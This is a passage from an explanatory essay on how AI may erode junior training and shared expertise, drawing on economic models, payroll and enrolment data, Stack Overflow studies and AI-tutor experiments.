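| 83 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 41% |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The senior lawyer loses little until AI nearly matches the trained lawyer, and then he loses quickly. The table holds the trained lawyer's output at 100, but if AI doubled that output and left the ratio unchanged, the senior lawyer's gain would double too. Rayo therefore calls the outcome "a race between the two" effects in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

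Rayo mentions several remedies, such as trained juniors agreeing to work for lower pay for some years, or governments offering loans and grants. He thinks it more reasonable for universities to bring students above AI's level before they start work. But a student who reaches that level at university pays for it herself, so she again faces the 55,000-dollar year unless AI also makes the teaching cheaper.

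### Who learns from whom

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that expertise can decline even if every junior still finds a job. In Ide's model, people are novices first and experts later. Because much of what experts know is tacit, meaning hard to write down, a novice learns by working beside an expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices would pay for a place with the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against future skill. They can offer at most to work for free, so the best experts have more applicants than places.

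Suppose a town has two outstanding lawyers with a skill of 10, who each need four juniors, and a third lawyer with a skill of 6, who can't attract any. AI then halves the number of juniors each practice needs. The outstanding lawyers keep two each, and the third lawyer hires the other four and opens a practice. The town gets more legal work done and all eight juniors still have jobs, but if juniors end up as skilled as the lawyer who trains them, the next generation's average skill falls from 10 to 8.

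The result reverses if AI also saves the best experts so much supervision time that they take on more juniors in total. In the example, each outstanding lawyer would have to handle twice as many cases just to keep all eight juniors. Technology that creates new work for juniors also speeds up growth in Ide's model. He thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but he has only anecdotes about where juniors go, such as graduates joining mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them.

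A good AI clone would weaken the model's main assumption. If software trained on a leading lawyer's cases could teach juniors what she knows, they wouldn't need one of her few apprenticeships. Whether the software could do this depends on how much of her judgment is in the records. An apprentice also sees what a senior lawyer notices but chooses not to write down.

### Knowledge that nobody replaces

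Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model everyone who learns, not only juniors. In their model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. People who work a problem out for themselves learn about their own case and add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares, but they ignore this benefit to others when they choose how hard to work. AI advises only on the particular case, and general knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it.

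Better AI advice improves each person's decisions today but leads people to put in less effort, so the stock of general knowledge shrinks. People still gain overall up to a point. If the advice becomes accurate enough, they end up worse off in the long run, and general knowledge can fall to zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse.

Whether general knowledge can recover from a collapse depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, meaning that a 1% lower reward cuts effort by 4%. When general knowledge is scarce, halving the stock cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If the elasticity is 2, people halve their effort, which is still more than enough, and knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

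If the elasticity is below 4, the trap disappears, but better AI advice still reduces the stock of general knowledge, and extremely accurate advice still leaves people worse off. Sharing what people learn more widely helps in every case, but the benefit grows slowly with the size of the community. In a large community, doubling the AI accuracy at which collapse sets in requires roughly squaring the community's size.

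Nobody has measured the elasticity, as *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out. A value above 4 seems high for doctors or lawyers, who must study for years to get a licence regardless of what AI can do. Acemoglu and colleagues make the same point about medical training. Such a high value seems more plausible for people learning to program or invest as a hobby, who can stop at any time.

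*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge, which looks weak now that AI systems prove new theorems. Acemoglu and colleagues did study a version in which AI adds some general knowledge. Knowledge then no longer falls to zero, but it can still get stuck at a low level. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike and that generations don't overlap, so it has no older people who pass on what they know and nobody who learns for pleasure. Generations do overlap in Ide's model, but that alone doesn't guarantee that the best knowledge survives.

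Acemoglu and colleagues suggest making AI advice less precise to keep people learning. Patients seem unlikely to accept worse medical advice for that reason. Better ways of sharing what people learn would meet less resistance, and they always help in their model.

### Fewer junior jobs at the same pay

The most detailed evidence on junior jobs comes from ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divides them into fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower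 than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths. The same calculation gave 15% a year earlier.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people in exposed occupations but didn't lay off more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly assists. Young people's employment fell in the first group. In the second, it followed no clear pattern, while employment of workers over 40 rose somewhat.

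Base pay has hardly changed, and new hires in exposed occupations start on much the same pay as they would have otherwise. In the training example, the cost therefore rises because some trainees can't find a paid junior job, while the rest earn the same as before. If one trainee in five faced the higher cost of 55,000 dollars, the average cost would rise to 35,000 and training would still be worth about 69,000 on average. That average overstates the value of training for the fifth who face the higher cost, since they may never complete it.

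AI may not be the main cause. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed during the pandemic, but they had lost that gain by late 2022, so the 17 points or so they have lost since then can't be a return to normal. The estimate barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it holds when they leave out technology firms. But it halves, from 18 points to 9, when they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. This could mean something else is hurting young graduates, such as schooling they missed in the pandemic. It could also be an effect of AI, since AI is best at what people learn from books.

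The gap is also much smaller in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 2 percentage points in the American Community Survey, which could be chance, compared with 13 in the payroll data. ADP's clients are larger than average, so small new firms may have hired some of the missing juniors.

Other researchers disagree about the cause more than about the facts. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also find a link only for younger workers, and conclude that the effect has raised overall unemployment slightly at most. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no sign that exposure was related to employment, but it looked at the whole workforce, where a fall among people in their early twenties barely shows. Economic Policy Institute's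 *Class of 2026* attributes new graduates' difficulties mainly to a weak job market with few openings because few people are changing jobs. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online career profiles instead of payroll records, attribute much of the decline to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis on their own data and still found a link with AI.

Pay data are some evidence that experience is holding its value. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis compares entry-level and experienced pay in 205 American occupations. Experienced workers earn 40% more than entry-level workers in the median occupation, less than 10% more among fast-food cooks, and over 100% more among lawyers. Greater exposure to AI is associated with wage growth that is 0.28 percentage points lower in occupations where experience earns nothing extra,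 and about 0.2 points higher where it earns the most.

These effects are small compared with the 2.2 points by which wage growth exceeded its pre-pandemic trend. They also don't show that the gap between juniors and seniors is widening, because Davis measures each occupation's overall wage growth. If an occupation hires fewer low-paid beginners, its average pay will rise even if nobody gets a raise.

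### Students leaving computer science

Students seem to have noticed the weak market for junior programmers. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes a boom that has turned to bust. At the University of Tennessee, MarketWatch reports, the number of computer-science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024 and then fell to 555 in a single year. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 seniors majoring in the subject and 34 juniors. Stanford awarded 70 fewer computer-science bachelor's degrees in 2026 than the year before, a drop of almost 14%, according to Bensen (2026), in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*

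The broadest figures come from a study of 1,019 colleges by Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Enrolment in computer-science courses fell by 4.6% in 2025–26, the first decline in about two decades, and the number of undergraduates studying computing at four-year colleges fell by 8.1%, to about 606,000. This account of the study comes from a machine-written brief on a Chinese news site, DoNews' *美国高校计算机专业选课人数二十年来首次下滑* (2026), so the details need some caution, but the other reports also describe a decline. The study doesn't show that AI caused the fall, which came after enrolment had more than doubled at places like Tennessee and technology firms had cut back hiring after the pandemic.

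Students can also leave the computer science major and still learn computing. Those in other subjects are taking it up, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026). A biologist who can direct an AI programmer may be worth more than a programmer who has never studied biology. Students are also still pursuing some fields that AI can imitate. The number of applicants to American law schools rose by about 18% for entry in 2025, according to the Law School Admission Council, though a weak job market always sends some graduates back to study.

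### Publishing for readers who never visit

Trained experts still have to decide how much of what they know to publish. Publishing builds their reputation, but it also provides training data for AI models that can answer questions in their place.

Suppose a tax lawyer spends 100 hours a year on a free blog, time worth 25,000 dollars at her usual rate. The blog has 10,000 readers, and one in 500 becomes a client who brings her 2,500 dollars in profit, so it earns her 50,000 dollars. If 60% of those readers instead get their answer from a chatbot that learned from the blog, and never see her name, she gains eight clients instead of 20 and earns 20,000 dollars. That is less than her time is worth, so she stops writing, even if the chatbot is no better than she is. She would have continued if at least half her readers had stayed.

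Question-and-answer sites give the clearest evidence that people share less in public. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other sites. Users' ratings of the posts didn't change, though they should have risen if ChatGPT had replaced only trivial questions.

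Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen also found a decline on Stack Overflow, mostly among newer users, but none in Reddit's communities for programmers. They suspect people stay where they enjoy each other's company. Lyu and colleagues, cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, found that the Wikipedia articles ChatGPT can best replace have lost more readers and editors than others.

These studies count posts, which are only a rough measure of shared knowledge. Nobody loses anything when someone asks a chatbot how to sort a list. But when a programmer solves a new problem with an AI system and the solution stays in a private chat, other programmers can't read it, though AI companies may learn from it.

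Developers of open-source software, which anyone may use and alter for free, face the same problem. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), by Miklós Koren, Gábor Békés, Julian Hinz and Aaron Lohmann, presents a model in which developers earn money or recognition when people visit their project, read its documentation and report bugs. An AI agent can build a program from the project's code without its user ever learning the project's name. AI makes software cheaper to write, including open-source software. But if developers earn only from direct contact with users, they share less as more people use agents, and everyone ends up worse off despite the higher productivity. This result weakens if AI companies or large users pay developers in another way.

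Tailwind, a popular free toolkit for designing websites, is the best-known case. Its founder, Adam Wathan, said in January 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, although more people than ever used the toolkit. Users found the company's paid products through its documentation. Revenue had fallen by close to 80%, and he had laid off three of his four engineers. This is one company, and some customers may have stopped buying because AI can now write the designs it sold, whether or not they still visited the documentation.

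After Stack Overflow agreed in May 2024 to let OpenAI use its content, several users tried to delete or deface their own answers. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the users. Website owners have more control over access to their content. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that between 2023 and 2024, new restrictions put 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in one widely used collection of web text off limits to AI crawlers. These sources held only about 5% of the text, and most belong to publishers, not individual experts.

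Platforms have done better than individual writers at charging AI companies for content. Reddit reportedly gets about $60 million a year from Google for access to its posts, and the people who wrote them get none of it. A single tax lawyer has little bargaining power, since a general model would give much the same answers without her blog. She has more to gain by keeping her case notes private than by publishing them.

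Other experts publish more. The economist Tyler Cowen has said that he now writes partly for AI readers, since their answers will reach more people than his articles do. This kind of influence suits someone with a salary but does little for a lawyer who needs clients.

### When easier advice leads to silence

Experts can also stop advising because their clients have become better at following advice. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Endogenous Vindication*, consider an engineer who must certify a project before a client can go ahead. Nobody, including her, knows how good her judgment is. The project succeeds if it is a good idea and the client puts in enough effort. Everyone sees the result, which affects what employers will pay her for routine work.

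Success raises the expert's reputation by the same amount however hard the client tried. Failure suggests that her judgment was wrong if the client made a serious effort, but it is weak evidence against her judgment if the client made little effort, because the client may be to blame.

Suppose good engineers judge projects correctly 90% of the time and poor ones 60%, and employers think that she is equally likely to be either. Her routine pay is 50,000 dollars if employers are sure that she is poor and 150,000 if they are sure that she is good, so she now earns 100,000. The model's formulas then give these figures:

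| | Client's effort costs a lot (effort 0.5) | Client's effort is cheaper (effort 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project succeeds | 37.5% | 60% |
| Her pay after a success | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| Her pay after a failure | 94,000 | 85,000 |
| Her average pay | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Her average pay is the same in both columns, but she risks losing 15,000 dollars instead of 6,000. If she dislikes risk enough and cares more about her income than about the client's gain, she certifies the project when the client's effort is expensive and refuses when that effort is cheap. When she refuses, the client gets nothing, although the project has become more promising.

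A lower fixed cost, such as a cheaper licence to start the project, never has this effect, because it doesn't make the client try harder. Making extra effort easier can backfire, and AI tools that help a client carry out a plan would often do that. Lukyanov and Vlasova claim only that the reversal can happen, not that it usually does. It also requires that the client can't proceed without the expert's certificate. A building owner who needs an engineer's signature may be in that position, but a client who can ask an AI system for a second opinion and go ahead anyway is not.

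The problem shrinks if employers have other ways to learn how good she is. If they occasionally see the quality of her routine work, her refusals only delay the point at which they find out.

### Reasons to train anyway

The same tools that take over junior work can also speed up learning. Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave Harvard physics students either a well-taught class or an AI tutor built for the course, and the students with the tutor learned about twice as much in less time. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support staff at one company and found that workers with an AI assistant and two months' experience did as well as unassisted workers with more than six months' experience. The assisted workers kept some of the gain when the system went down, so they had probably learned from it.

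How much AI tools harm learning depends heavily on their design. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems, but once the researchers took it away, they did 17% worse than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of this harm. A junior lawyer with a memo due by noon will probably use the ordinary kind.

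If faster learning cut the training in the example from five years to four, the training would be worth about 37,000 dollars even at the higher cost of 55,000 a year. Five years of training at that cost would also break even if the extra senior pay were about 21,600 dollars a year instead of 20,000. In fields where clients pay for judgment that a model can't predict, or for checking what AI produces, higher pay for that work could easily add the extra 1,600 dollars.

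People have mostly acquired senior skills by doing the junior work that AI now does. A lawyer learns to spot a missing clause in a contract partly by having once left one out. Firms that want people who can check AI's work in ten years may have to pay juniors to draft memos that nobody needs, as airlines pay pilots to practise in simulators. They would still risk losing those juniors to rivals, so regulators or professional bodies may have to require such training, as they do for doctors.

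If too few people train, those who do should become scarcer and earn more. Richard Freeman showed in the 1970s that engineering went through cycles of this kind. High starting salaries attracted many students, who graduated together several years later and pushed salaries down, which discouraged the next group. Computer science may be following the same path, in which case the 34 juniors at Carleton College will face less competition than the 73 seniors. But a shortage raises salaries only if firms still need people when it comes, as they did in the 1970s, when no software could replace the missing engineers.
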